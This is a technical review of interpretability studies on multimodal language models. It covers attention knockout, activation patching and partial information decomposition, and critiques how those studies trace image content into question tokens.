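*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the features that images of an ImageNet class activate most in LLaVA 1.5 with those that text about the same class activates most. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined, a result the paper presents as preliminary. Some features may activate strongly on nearly every input, so one should compare this overlap with the overlap for mismatched classes, such as images of dogs and text about pianos.

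*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) summarises what a feature responds to in images and in text, and scores whether the two summaries agree. It reports that a high share of features have both kinds of summary. In every layer, a loss that imposes more structure on the image features raised the share of features whose summaries agree, by up to 4.3%. The language model was the same throughout, so this measure too depends partly on the autoencoder.

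### Testing for transfer and use

In a language model, a dog feature at a text position may come from the word "dog", the picture, or both. Changing the picture while holding the text fixed can separate these sources. For example, one can ask "What is the animal doing?" about different pictures and record the dog feature at the token "animal". If the feature is active in 70% of runs with a picture of a dog but only 4% with a picture of a cat, the image must have caused the difference, because the words are identical. At the word "dog" in a caption, the same feature would be active with any picture, so measuring it there would not reveal transfer.

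The feature may still play no part in the answer. A later layer can ignore it, or the answer token can read the dog directly from the image positions. To test for use, one removes the feature's contribution from the representation at that position,

$$h'=h-f_j\,d_j ,$$

and runs the remaining layers. A fall in the probability of the correct answer indicates that the network was using the feature there. Removing another feature of similar strength is a necessary comparison, since any disturbance of this size might do some damage. If nothing changes, the network may have ignored the feature, or found the same information at another position.

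*SAVERA* (2026) recounts that Mateusz Pach and colleagues changed a multimodal language model's output by altering sparse features in its vision encoder. To learn whether the altered content reached the answer directly or through the question tokens, researchers have to block one of these routes or replace the representations along it by activation patching.

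## Blocking or replacing representations inside the network

Blocking a route inside the network, or replacing the representations along it, leaves the input picture and question unchanged. These methods can therefore test individually the routes that input ablation removes all at once.

### Attention knockout

*Attention knockout* closes a route by changing the attention mask. Mor Geva and colleagues developed it in 2023 to trace how a text-only model recalls facts. The experimenter picks a set of source positions $S$, such as all image tokens, a set of receiving positions $R$, such as the question tokens, and a range of layers. In those layers the mask becomes

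$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j>i,\ \text{or if } i\in R \text{ and } j\in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The receivers now give the sources a weight of exactly zero, as the causal mask does with future positions. Everything else runs as before. The experimenter notes the probability $p_1$ of the network's answer without the block and the probability $p_2$ of the same answer with it, and computes the relative change

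$$100\cdot\frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}.$$

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the change is −75%. Repeating the measurement while moving the blocked range up through the network gives a curve that dips at the layers where the answer depends on the path.

A fall on this scale can't exceed 100%, but a rise from 0.20 to 0.80 counts as +300%, so a few large rises can outweigh many falls in an average.

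A knockout also increases the receiver's remaining attention weights, because they still have to sum to one. If a question token had 60% of its attention on the image, blocking the image multiplies all its other weights by 2.5. As with unusual inputs in ablation, part of the damage may come from this unfamiliar mixture rather than from the missing content.

Researchers have since used knockout on models that process video with sound, and some have combined it with measures of shared and unique information. But most of the evidence comes from models that process pictures and text.

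### From the picture to the question, and from there to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used knockout on four LLaVA models: Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b, and both the 7b and the 13b version of LLaVA-1.5. All four have the same image encoder. The language model has 40 layers in LLaVA-1.5-13b and 32 in the others. The image comes before the question in the input, and the network computes its answer at the last position of the sequence.

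The questions came from GQA. The researchers kept six types on which LLaVA-1.5-13b did well:

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | Is the door made of wood or metal? | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striped, the bed or the door? | 1,000 |
| Choose a relation | Is the door to the left or right of the bed? | 964 |
| Compare attributes | What do the bike and the dog have in common? | 570 |
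| Logic about objects | Are any women or men running? | 991 |
| Query an attribute | In which part of the picture is the dog? | 1,000 |

They blocked attention in nine layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, blocking attention from the last position to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on the last question type. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% for attribute-choice questions, and the effect was concentrated in the middle layers.

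Preventing the question tokens from attending to the image caused the largest changes, with dips at two depths. Blocking roughly layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability by about 60% on average. Blocking around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six types and by less for comparison and logic. Image content therefore enters the question tokens in the lower layers and moves from them to the last position in the middle layers.

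Zhang and colleagues then split the image patches into those that contained the objects in the question and all others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first dip, while blocking the relevant ones caused most of the second. They conclude that the network first transfers a general impression of the scene and later the details that the question requires. However, the two groups usually differ in size, which could affect the results. LLaVA-1.5 cuts a picture into 576 patches, so if the relevant objects cover 60 of them, blocking the others blocks 516. This would disturb the question tokens more than blocking 60, even if every patch contributed equally. The second dip is better evidence because the relevant patches had the larger effect despite usually being the smaller group. To check whether group size explains the first dip, one could block as many randomly chosen patches as there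 are relevant ones.

In questions that offered a choice of attribute or category, the second transfer moved much image content to the tokens of the correct option and hardly any to those of the wrong one. Blocking the flow of information from the wrong option to the last position made the correct answer more probable.

The number of stages that appear depends on how many layers are blocked at once. The researchers tried ranges from 1 to 15 layers on one question type. As the range grew, the dips became deeper and gradually merged, since a wide range covers both transfers. In Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b, the curve for the whole image had only one dip even with a range of nine layers, which is more than a quarter of that network. They still infer two stages there, because the relevant image patches mattered more in the layers that followed the lower ones, where the other patches mattered more. Information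 moves from image to question and then from question to last position in all four models, but it is less certain that there are exactly two stages.

If blocking covers only a narrow range of layers, a question token can still get nearly the same information in the next layer. A small effect at a given layer therefore doesn't mean that no useful information reaches the token there.

Another test avoids this problem by deleting the image tokens from all the remaining layers, so no later layer can make up for the deletion. Zhang and colleagues did this for the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, and accuracy stayed the same. By that point, the other tokens already held all the image content that these questions required.

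These results are about the answer, but a test of directed help has to measure the text stream itself. One of their experiments comes close. They decoded the ten most likely words at every question position in the last layer, with and without the block, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Blocking the image in the lower layers sharply reduced the overlap, so the image does change what the question tokens hold. The overlap can't show whether the change is an improvement, because it falls whether the new words are better or worse.

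### Choosing between two descriptions of a video

*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B could choose the true description of a video. Each model received 16 frames and two descriptions in Italian that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl is upset about a cockroach or a loud noise. The test included 1,600 pairs of descriptions each for spatial, causal and temporal relations. The researchers inserted each description as the model's answer and counted the decision as correct if the true one got the higher probability.

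They prevented parts of the text from reading the video in all layers at once. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Text that could not read the video | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
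| Inserted answer | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| All of it (no video) | −13 | −19 | −13 | −15 |

Video content thus acts mainly through the two options. The question in this study is only a fixed instruction to choose the correct description and names nothing in the video, so this result does not contradict the earlier finding that image content enters the question. In both studies, visual content goes to the words that describe what the network has to look for.

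The table also shows how one path can compensate for another. Blocking the instruction and both options lowers Qwen's accuracy on causal pairs by 15.5 points, while removing the video lowers it by 19. The difference of about 3.5 points presumably comes through the direct path from video to answer. This path matters only when the main route is closed, since blocking the inserted answer alone doesn't lower accuracy. The 3.5-point figure is rough because the accuracies with and without video are rounded to whole points.

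Compensation may also explain why blocking option A always did more damage than blocking option B. If A comes first, as the letters suggest, B's tokens can still get video content by attending to A's tokens. The causal mask keeps A's tokens from attending to B's, so they can't compensate in this way.

Testa and colleagues also blocked one kind of word at a time within the options. Blocking nouns consistently had one of the largest effects, and in LLaVA-OneVision, blocking the words that distinguished the two descriptions often had the largest. But a description may contain more nouns than verbs or prepositions, and blocking more tokens does more damage, so the effect per token would be a fairer comparison.

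The researchers applied the block at all layers in a single run and used the logit lens on each layer of that run. In the resulting curves, the true description pulls ahead from about layer 22. Unlike the curves for the LLaVA family, these show when the decision becomes readable as words, which can be long after the content has moved from the video to the text.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the models use video to judge temporal relations. Both models preferred the true description in fewer than half of the pairs, although they reached 77% and 73% when they only had to answer with A or B. With sentences containing "while", they were right in 13% and 17% of cases. A bias toward certain wordings evidently affects these scores more than the video does.

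### What happens when only correct answers count

Zhang and colleagues analysed only questions that the model had answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how the network succeeds, but it biases the measurement. Because a correct answer can only stay correct or become wrong, any disturbance, even an irrelevant one, will look harmful.

The video experiment included all pairs, so one can calculate the size of this effect. Blocking the path from the video to Qwen's task instruction changed 8.19% of the decisions on spatial pairs but raised accuracy by 0.06 points. Of the 1,600 pairs, about 65 went from right to wrong and 66 from wrong to right. If the researchers had kept only the roughly 1,070 pairs that Qwen got right before the block, they would have seen accuracy fall from 100% to 94% and might have concluded that the path mattered.

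This bias alone would produce an effect much smaller than 60%. The smaller drops warrant more caution, especially for yes-or-no questions, where lucky guesses are common. A sample of correct answers also doesn't show whether wrong answers arise because image content never reaches the question or because the last position fails to pick it up.

### When picture and text disagree

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network a model chooses between a picture and a passage of text that support different answers. They used 2,000 such cases, each with an instruction specifying which source to follow. Their main models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and they blocked three layers at a time.

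They did not measure the answer's probability by itself. They kept only the words for the two competing answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and compared the results before the block, $P$, and after it, $\tilde P$:

$$I=\operatorname{sign}\big[\tilde P(\text{right})-P(\text{right})\big]\cdot\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{\tilde P(y)} .$$

With one word per answer, a shift from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.60 gives −0.33. The measure ignores damage that reduces the probability of both answers by the same factor. If a block lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.08 and of the wrong one from 0.10 to 0.01, the relative change is −90% but $I$ is zero. The measure is therefore well suited to finding where the balance between the modalities shifts, but it can't be used to detect that a block has severely damaged the network.

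Preventing the instruction tokens from reading the source they named had a large effect, while preventing the generated tokens from reading the picture or the passage had almost none. The instruction's closeness to the answer doesn't fully explain this. The prompt also contained a request to answer in a single word, and blocking those tokens had little effect, even when the researchers swapped the order of the two requests.

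With the logit lens, the choice became visible in the deep layers. In cases that the model went on to answer correctly, the instruction tokens favoured the right answer about half the time in the lower layers, which is chance, and over 95% of the time in the deep layers. When the model followed the wrong source, the instruction tokens usually favoured the wrong answer too, which suggests that the error occurred before the model began its answer.

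Zhang, Xu and colleagues traced the shift to a few attention heads. In the lower layers, attention passed on content from both sources about equally, and in the deep layers a few heads strengthened the source named in the instruction. Silencing the 40 strongest heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 5% of the total, reduced how often the model followed the text as instructed from 100% to around 40%. Silencing random heads had little effect. Amplifying the 30 strongest heads corrected up to about 60% of the cases the model had got wrong.

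Silencing 30 of these heads hardly affected other abilities. Accuracy went from 63.1 to 63.3 on TextVQA and from 68.3 to 66.9 on the general knowledge test MMLU, so the heads seem fairly specialised. But the researchers had chosen these heads for this effect, so random heads are as weak a control as random neurons were in GPT-J. Heads that strengthen whatever a text-only instruction asks for would be a stronger control.

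They also tested longer answers by asking for captions of pictures alongside a misleading text. Blocking the path from picture to instruction in layers 14 to 16 lowered the caption score METEOR from 20.0 to 2.3, while blocking the direct path from the picture to the generated tokens left it at 20.0. METEOR rewards words that a caption shares with human captions, and even a caption of the wrong picture would probably share words such as "a" and "man". A score of 2.3 may therefore mean that the block did more than withhold the picture and stopped the model from writing captions at all. Reading a few of the outputs would show whether it did.

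### Activation patching

Knockout shows that the network depends on a path under the given conditions, but not what passed along the path or whether that content would be enough to produce the answer. *Activation patching* can show both. It runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, and replaces an internal representation in one run with one from the other.

Suppose the question is "Is the animal a puppy or a goat?" The experimenter runs the network on a picture of a puppy and saves its representations. With a picture of a goat, the network gives "puppy" a probability of 0.10. The experimenter now repeats the goat run, but at one position and layer inserts the representation from the puppy run. If the probability of "puppy" rises to 0.60, the patch has added

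$$P_{\text{patched}}(\text{puppy})-P_{\text{goat}}(\text{puppy})=0.60-0.10=0.50 .$$

If the patched position is in the question, whose words are the same in both runs, the result is strong evidence of transfer from image to text. It also shows that the transferred content is enough to change the answer while the rest of the network is still processing the goat image. Patching in the opposite direction, from the goat run into the puppy run, tests whether the network needs what the position normally holds.

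The choice of replacement matters a lot, as it does in input ablation. Earlier work on BLIP, a model in which text tokens read the image by cross-attention, had corrupted the picture with random noise. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had warned that noise can produce misleading results in text models, because it drives the network into states that normal input never causes. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, therefore used pairs of real pictures that differ mainly in one thing, such as a puppy and a goat both lying on grass. With noise, BLIP's position-wise sub-layers seemed to matter only in the last layers, but with the picture pairs they seemed to matter in the middle layers. Pictures in which an image generator had replaced one element gave much the same result as the pairs, though this agreement doesn't prove that the pairs reveal the true mechanism.

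Golovanevsky and colleagues patched single attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three cross-attention heads in BLIP had strong effects across all their tasks. One of them connected words with the matching parts of the image, such as "angry" with the mouth. Another attended away from the object on most tasks. In LLaVA, the heads that had strong effects across all tasks mostly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches with extreme weights. The researchers conclude that cross-attention ties words to image regions, while LLaVA's self-attention does not.

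The knockout results reveal a flaw in their comparison. They examined attention from the word for the correct answer in BLIP, but from the label that introduces the model's reply, at the end of the prompt, in LLaVA. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues report that image content in LLaVA reaches the question tokens first, and that the end of the prompt receives very little directly from the image. LLaVA may well have heads that tie words to image regions, at the question tokens and in lower layers. The difference between the two architectures could therefore come from examining different positions.

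They also infer that BLIP relies more on the picture than on the text, because patching changed its preference for the right answer by up to 20% when the picture was changed and only 6% when the text was changed. These figures aren't comparable, because there is no common unit for how much was changed in each case. They changed the text by replacing both answer options with unrelated ones, so that neither fitted the picture, whereas they could change the picture to one that fitted the wrong option.

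### A single token as the gateway

Knockout and patching can also locate the tokens through which an image influences the model's output. In *The Narrow Gate* (2024), Serra and colleagues compared models that generate both images and text with models that generate only text. In the models that generate only text, many image tokens pass content to the text. In Chameleon, which generates both, most of this content passes through the single token that marks the end of the image. Disabling this token worsened the model's performance on questions about images, and modifying it changed how the model interpreted the image.

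This token's position suits it to the role. It comes after all the image tokens, so it can attend to every one of them, and all the later text tokens can attend to it. But the architecture doesn't force image information to pass through it, because the later text tokens can also attend to the image tokens directly.

Experimenters using knockout therefore have to decide whether the end marker belongs to the image or to the text. If they block only the image patches, the question tokens can still attend to the marker, and the results will suggest that Chameleon hardly depends on the image. Blocking the marker too would reverse that conclusion. Any report of a weak effect from blocking the image should state which special tokens the block included.

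### Moving later image representations to earlier layers

Models often do worse when the same information comes as a picture instead of text. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B counts objects correctly 79.3% of the time from a list of words, but 70.9% of the time from a picture. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used patching to find where the processing differs. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on counting, arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene, each in a picture version and a text version.

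They first looked for the *circuit* for each version, meaning a small set of attention heads and neurons, at specific positions, that is enough for the task. Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. To test a circuit, they kept its components and replaced all the others with their values from a prompt that has a different answer. If $D$ is the difference between the logits of the right answer and the other answer, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

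$$\frac{D_{\text{circuit kept}}-D_{\text{all replaced}}}{D_{\text{full network}}-D_{\text{all replaced}}} .$$

If the value is 4 for the full network, −4 when everything is replaced and 2.4 when only the circuit is kept, the score is 0.8. The researchers chose the smallest circuits that scored above 0.8, which contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures.

The two circuits for a task had little in common. After a correction for chance, their overlap was close to zero at the positions of the picture or its text equivalent, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. Yet when Nikankin and colleagues replaced the question or last-position part of one circuit with the same part of the other, faithfulness stayed high. Replacing the part for the picture or its text equivalent did no better than using random components. The swap method could explain part of that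 failure, because a list of words and hundreds of picture patches have no matching positions, so the researchers had to switch each component on at every position in the list or picture.

Two nearly separate sets of components at the question tokens can each enable the model to answer. In any knockout experiment, if the answer survives silencing the first set, the second may have taken over.

The remaining difference therefore lies in how the network processes the image itself. Nikankin and colleagues compared the image representations with those of the equivalent text and found that they slowly became more similar from layer to layer. By the time they were highly similar, information from the image had already passed to the later tokens. This agrees with the early transfer in the LLaVA models.

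To give the question tokens earlier access to image representations from a later layer, they ran the network once, saved that layer's representations at all image positions, and inserted them at the same positions in an earlier layer during a second run. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. On 3,000 ordinary questions from the VQAv2 collection, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral, and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma.

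These are the gains for the best pair of layers in each case, chosen by accuracy. For the 28 layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, the rule they describe allows nearly 600 combinations of source layer, target layer and number of layers, and some of the best pairs fall outside that rule. They describe no separate set of pictures on which they tested the choice, so chance has probably inflated the figures. One large result, a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral on the mood of scenes, also raises the average considerably.

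The gain could also come from passing the image through some layers twice. To test this, the researchers passed the text versions through some layers twice, and text gained less than the pictures in about 79% of comparisons. But text had less room to improve. All three models already judged the mood of more than 97% of written scenes correctly, and two of them solved 99% of the written sums. A fairer control would use only tasks on which text and pictures start from similar accuracy, such as facts for Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 73.5% with text and 68.1% with pictures. On that task, moving the image representations added 0.3 points, and the text control did better in more than half of the layer combinations.

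## Splitting the information into shared, unique and joint parts

If a knockout leaves the answer unchanged, the blocked content may have been useless, or it may also have been available elsewhere. *Partial information decomposition* tries to separate these cases by dividing the information two modalities give about a target into a shared part, a part unique to each modality, and a part that appears only when both are available.

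### Three equations for four unknowns

The unit is the bit. If $X$ is an input or a representation and $Y$ is the target, such as the right answer, their *mutual information* is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$, the *entropy*, is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing $X$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A representation that always reveals the answer then holds 1 bit of information about it, and an unrelated one holds none. No representation can hold more information about $Y$ than $H(Y)$, which is at most $\log_2 k$ for $k$ possible answers, so readers can check published figures against this limit.

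The decomposition comes from Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. For two sources there are four parts: *redundant* information $R$, *unique* information $U_1$ and $U_2$, and *synergistic* information $S$. They satisfy

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S,$$
$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2 .$$

The left-hand sides can be measured in principle. Subtracting $I(X_2;Y)$ from the total leaves $U_1+S$, the information lost when $X_1$ is withheld. Input ablation therefore mixes the information a modality supplies alone with the information it supplies only in combination with the other. Subtracting both single-source terms from the total leaves $S-R$, which is the Shapley interaction in bits. This difference can be zero because redundancy and synergy are both absent or because they are present in equal amounts. Williams and Beer designed the decomposition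 partly to explain why an older measure of this kind was sometimes negative.

In two simple cases, the equations are enough to find all four parts. Suppose $Y$ is the result of a coin toss, and a photograph and a spoken announcement each reveal it. All three measurable quantities are then 1 bit, so $U_1=U_2=1-R$ and $S=R-1$. Since no part may be negative, $R$ must be 1 and the others zero, which means the photograph and the announcement are entirely redundant.

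The opposite case is exclusive-or, where $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of two independent random bits is 1. Given either bit alone, $Y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $I(X_1;Y)=I(X_2;Y)=0$, and $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zero. Both bits together determine $Y$, so $S=1$. Detecting a dubbed clip is a task of this kind if neither the voice nor the face alone gives any hint.

Usually the equations aren't enough. If $Y$ is 1 only when both bits are 1, each bit alone provides 0.311 bits and the pair provides 0.811. Both of these solutions fit:

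| | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Solution B | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |

Any value of $R$ between 0 and 0.311 would also fit. Someone has to define redundancy, and the definition decides the split.

### Competing definitions of redundancy

To measure the shared information $R$, Williams and Beer took each outcome of $Y$, found how much information the less informative source gives about it, and averaged over the outcomes. This can produce odd results. Suppose a clip's soundtrack reveals only whether the speaker is an adult or a child, and the picture reveals only whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The two facts are independent, the two options for each are equally likely, and the target $Y$ is both facts together. Each source gives one bit about every outcome, so this rule gives $R=1$, joint information $S=1$ and no unique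 information. But the two bits concern different things, and most people would call both unique.

Several researchers proposed replacements. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) points out that one can build the four parts from any measure of redundancy, and offers a new one. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) lists others. Much of the work on multimodal networks uses a definition that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014:

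$$R=\max_{q\in\Delta_p}\big[I_q(X_1;X_2)-I_q(X_1;X_2\mid Y)\big],$$

where $\Delta_p$ contains every distribution $q$ with $q(x_1,y)=p(x_1,y)$ and $q(x_2,y)=p(x_2,y)$. These distributions preserve how each source relates to the target but can change how the sources occur together. The idea is that redundant and unique information should depend only on each source's own relation to the target, and that only synergy should depend on the pairing. This definition selects solution A in the table, and it makes both bits unique in the example with the speaker and the scene.

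The decomposition gets even harder with more sources. Three sources give 18 parts, according to *Multivariate information measures* (2011), so researchers with sound, video and text usually analyse two modalities at a time.

### Estimates for real data

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended the decomposition to large multimodal datasets, using Bertschinger's definition and two new estimators. The first groups each modality's inputs into clusters, typically 20, and solves the optimisation exactly for the clusters. The second trains small neural networks to approximate the best $q$ without clustering.

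Both estimators gave the correct values for simple logical functions, including exclusive-or. A harder test used artificial data whose label depended only on content common to both modalities. The clustering estimator found 0.16 bits of redundancy and 0.05 bits of synergy, and the neural estimator found 0.29 bits of redundancy and no synergy. The reference value was 0.58 bits of redundancy, but this is an upper bound that Liang and colleagues derived from the accuracy of the best classifier, so part of the shortfall may not be an error. In all four tests with a single kind of information, the estimators gave the correct part the largest value, but the amounts were less reliable.

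On a collection of sarcastic and sincere video clips, synergy made up 0.30 of 0.46 bits, which is plausible for sarcasm. On VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, two collections of questions about images, the clustering estimator gave synergy as 75% and 83% of the total. But those totals, 6.58 and 6.19 bits, are impossible, because the experimenters had kept only questions answered "yes" or "no", and such answers carry at most 1 bit. The neural estimator gave totals within that limit, 0.49 and 0.06 bits, with synergy at about 33% and 50%. Synergy was the largest part under both estimators, as one would expect for VQA 2.0, where the same question comes with different pictures and different answers, but the size of its share remains unclear.

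These figures describe the data. To describe a trained network, Liang and colleagues replaced the right answer with the network's prediction. Across many networks, the unique information of a modality correlated at 0.8 with the performance lost when that modality was missing. Some modalities with at most 0.05 bits of unique information still mattered, and in this group the loss correlated at 0.73 with synergy and at only 0.01 with redundancy. This agrees with the equations, since withholding the first modality removes $U_1+S$ and leaves the redundant information available from the second.

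None of the four parts has a direction. Redundancy and synergy belong to both sources equally, so the decomposition by itself can't show that A helps B. One could measure how much A helps B, in bits, by computing $I(X_B;Y)=R+U_B$ for stream B's representation once with the path from A open and once with it cut, then comparing the two values.

The split also depends on which two sources one chooses. Liang and colleagues show this with points on a plane, each belonging to one of two groups. Switching from a point's two coordinates to its angle and distance leaves the total information about the group the same but drastically changes the four parts. Inside a network, the sources are usually sets of token positions, and what those positions hold changes from layer to layer.

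### A score that counts only unique information

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, turned the decomposition into one percentage per modality. They cluster a model's text, image and output embeddings, compute the four parts with a faster algorithm for the same definition, and take

$$C_i=\frac{U_i}{U_1+U_2}.$$

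The score leaves out redundant and synergistic information. For two copies of a bit and for exclusive-or, both unique parts are zero and the score is 0/0, so it is undefined when the modalities overlap completely or matter only together. In a test with two independent random numbers, the score was around 50% for each whether the target was their sum or their product. It therefore can't distinguish between a network that adds up two separate judgements and one in which the modalities interact.

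The scores for real models are also hard to interpret. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 57.9% for text on the GQA questions. In another experiment, replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's average score only from 57.4% to 52.3%, although the filler contained no question. The discussion of this result describes the change as an increase. Filler may influence the model's output, which is the target here, and the text positions may also hold content from the image.

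Amit and colleagues list 0.399 bits unique to text, 0.946 bits unique to the image and a text score of 52% for a question about whether a utensil looks clean and black, but the formula gives 30% for these values. It is also unclear what a decomposition for a single question means, because all the quantities are averages over a distribution. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) describes measurement for single samples as an open problem and proposes a method.

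### Following the four parts through LLaVA

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied the decomposition at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B to find out whether the models keep combining the picture and the question until the end, or translate the picture into the language stream early and reason there. They call the second pattern *modal transduction*, and expected that under it vision-unique information would peak early and language-unique information would dominate late.

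They used the six types of GQA question from the knockout experiments on LLaVA, with at least 900 correctly answered questions per type and model. Their procedure, PID Flow, has four steps:

1. At each layer, average the representations at all image positions into one vector, and those at all question positions into another.
2. Shorten both vectors by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Here it kept 95% of the variance.
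3. Transform the shortened vectors with a *normalizing flow*, an invertible neural network that learns to give data a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution.
4. Treat everything as Gaussian and compute the mutual information from correlations. For two numbers with correlation $\rho$, it is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$.

The reported values for LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 31, in bits, were:

| Task | Redundant | Language-unique | Vision-unique | Synergistic | Language-unique share |
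|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 1.13 | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 74.5% |
| Choose a category | 7.74 | 15.40 | 5.31 | 3.54 | 48.1% |
| Choose a relation | 0.13 | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 93.6% |
| Compare attributes | 0.22 | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 95.9% |
| Logic about objects | 0.07 | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 92.7% |
| Query an attribute | 0.03 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 97.3% |
| Average | 1.55 | 18.05 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 82.4% |

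Vision-unique information was highest at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. Language-unique information rose slightly, levelled off or dipped, and then climbed steeply from about layer 19. Redundancy was notably high when the task was to choose a category, which Wu and colleagues attribute to categories having strong representations in both modalities. LLaVA-1.6-7B, which processes images at higher resolution, gave nearly the same curves, with an average correlation of 0.96 across layers and an average language-unique share of 80.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models convert the visual evidence and then make decisions in language space, rather than fusing the modalities at the end.

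Applying Amit and colleagues' formula to the averages in the table would give text about 93%, compared with the 57.9% they report for the same model on GQA. The two studies chose different targets and estimators, so we can't tell from the gap which figure is closer to the truth, but it does show that a single percentage means little without the procedure used to calculate it.

### Where information sits and where it came from

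"Language-unique" means that the information is available at the question positions and not at the image positions. It does not mean that the information came from the words. A small example makes the difference clear. Let every picture show a car and a bike, each of them red or blue at random, and let the question ask for the colour of one of the two, also chosen at random. The image positions hold both colours throughout. The question positions hold only the question at first, and after the transfer they also hold the colour it asks about. The equations alone determine the parts:

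| | Redundant | Vision-unique | Language-unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the transfer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The picture alone gives half a bit of information about the answer, because the two vehicles have the same colour half of the time, and then it doesn't matter which one the question is about. After the transfer, half a bit counts as unique to language, although the question's words contain no information about any colour.

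The example also weakens the argument against fusion. The network used the question to select one colour from the picture, which requires both modalities. Synergy then vanished because the finished answer was in one place. Combining the modalities successfully would therefore leave low synergy in the late layers, so low synergy there can't distinguish translation from fusion.

The decline of vision-unique information is also weak evidence. LLaVA's image tokens can't attend to the question, so they contain at most as much information about the answer as the picture alone does. Each layer computes the image positions only from those of the previous layer, so together these positions can lose information about a fixed answer but never gain any. This rule holds a little less strictly when the positions are averaged into one vector, but we should still expect a decline with depth even if no image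 content ever reached the text.

The amounts and the timing also don't suggest that vision-unique information is converted into language-unique information. Vision-unique information started at 2 to 8 bits and language-unique information ended at 13 to 25, so conversion can't account for most of the language-unique information. The steep climb began near layer 19, whereas the knockout experiments showed that image content enters the question tokens mainly in the lower layers, up to around layer 10. By layer 31, the question positions have at most one more layer in which to pass anything to the last position, so their share of the information at that depth doesn't measure their share in the decision.

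### Can the bits be right?

The totals depend on how the target $Y$ is defined. Wu and colleagues describe it as the discrete task label in the main text, but in the appendix they use the logit of the correct answer or a transformed version of its probability.

If $Y$ is a label, the reported totals, which run from 13.62 to 31.99, are impossible. Even if 900 questions all had different answers, the entropy of those answers would be $\log_2 900\approx 9.8$ bits. A label would need more than 12,000 different values to reach the lowest total. A yes-or-no answer, which is enough for a logic question such as "Are any women or men running?", carries at most 1 bit.

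If $Y$ is a logit, this limit doesn't apply, because a continuous number can in principle carry any amount of information. But by the Gaussian formula, the average total of 22.28 bits means that the two vectors leave only about $4\times10^{-14}$ of the logit's variance unexplained, which isn't credible for averaged and shortened vectors and a sample of this size. The result would also mean something different, because the logit of the correct answer measures how strongly the model favours that answer. A representation can contain information about the model's confidence without containing information about whether the answer is "left" or "right".

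The flow may be one source of the excess. Wu and colleagues rely on a theorem that invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, which is true when they act on each variable separately. But according to the appendix, their flows take a representation and the target together as input, and a joint transformation can create mutual information. For example, replacing $(x,y)$ with $(x,x+y)$ is invertible, but it makes two independent variables dependent. Unless the flows were built to transform the representation and the target separately, the theorem doesn't apply to the estimates.

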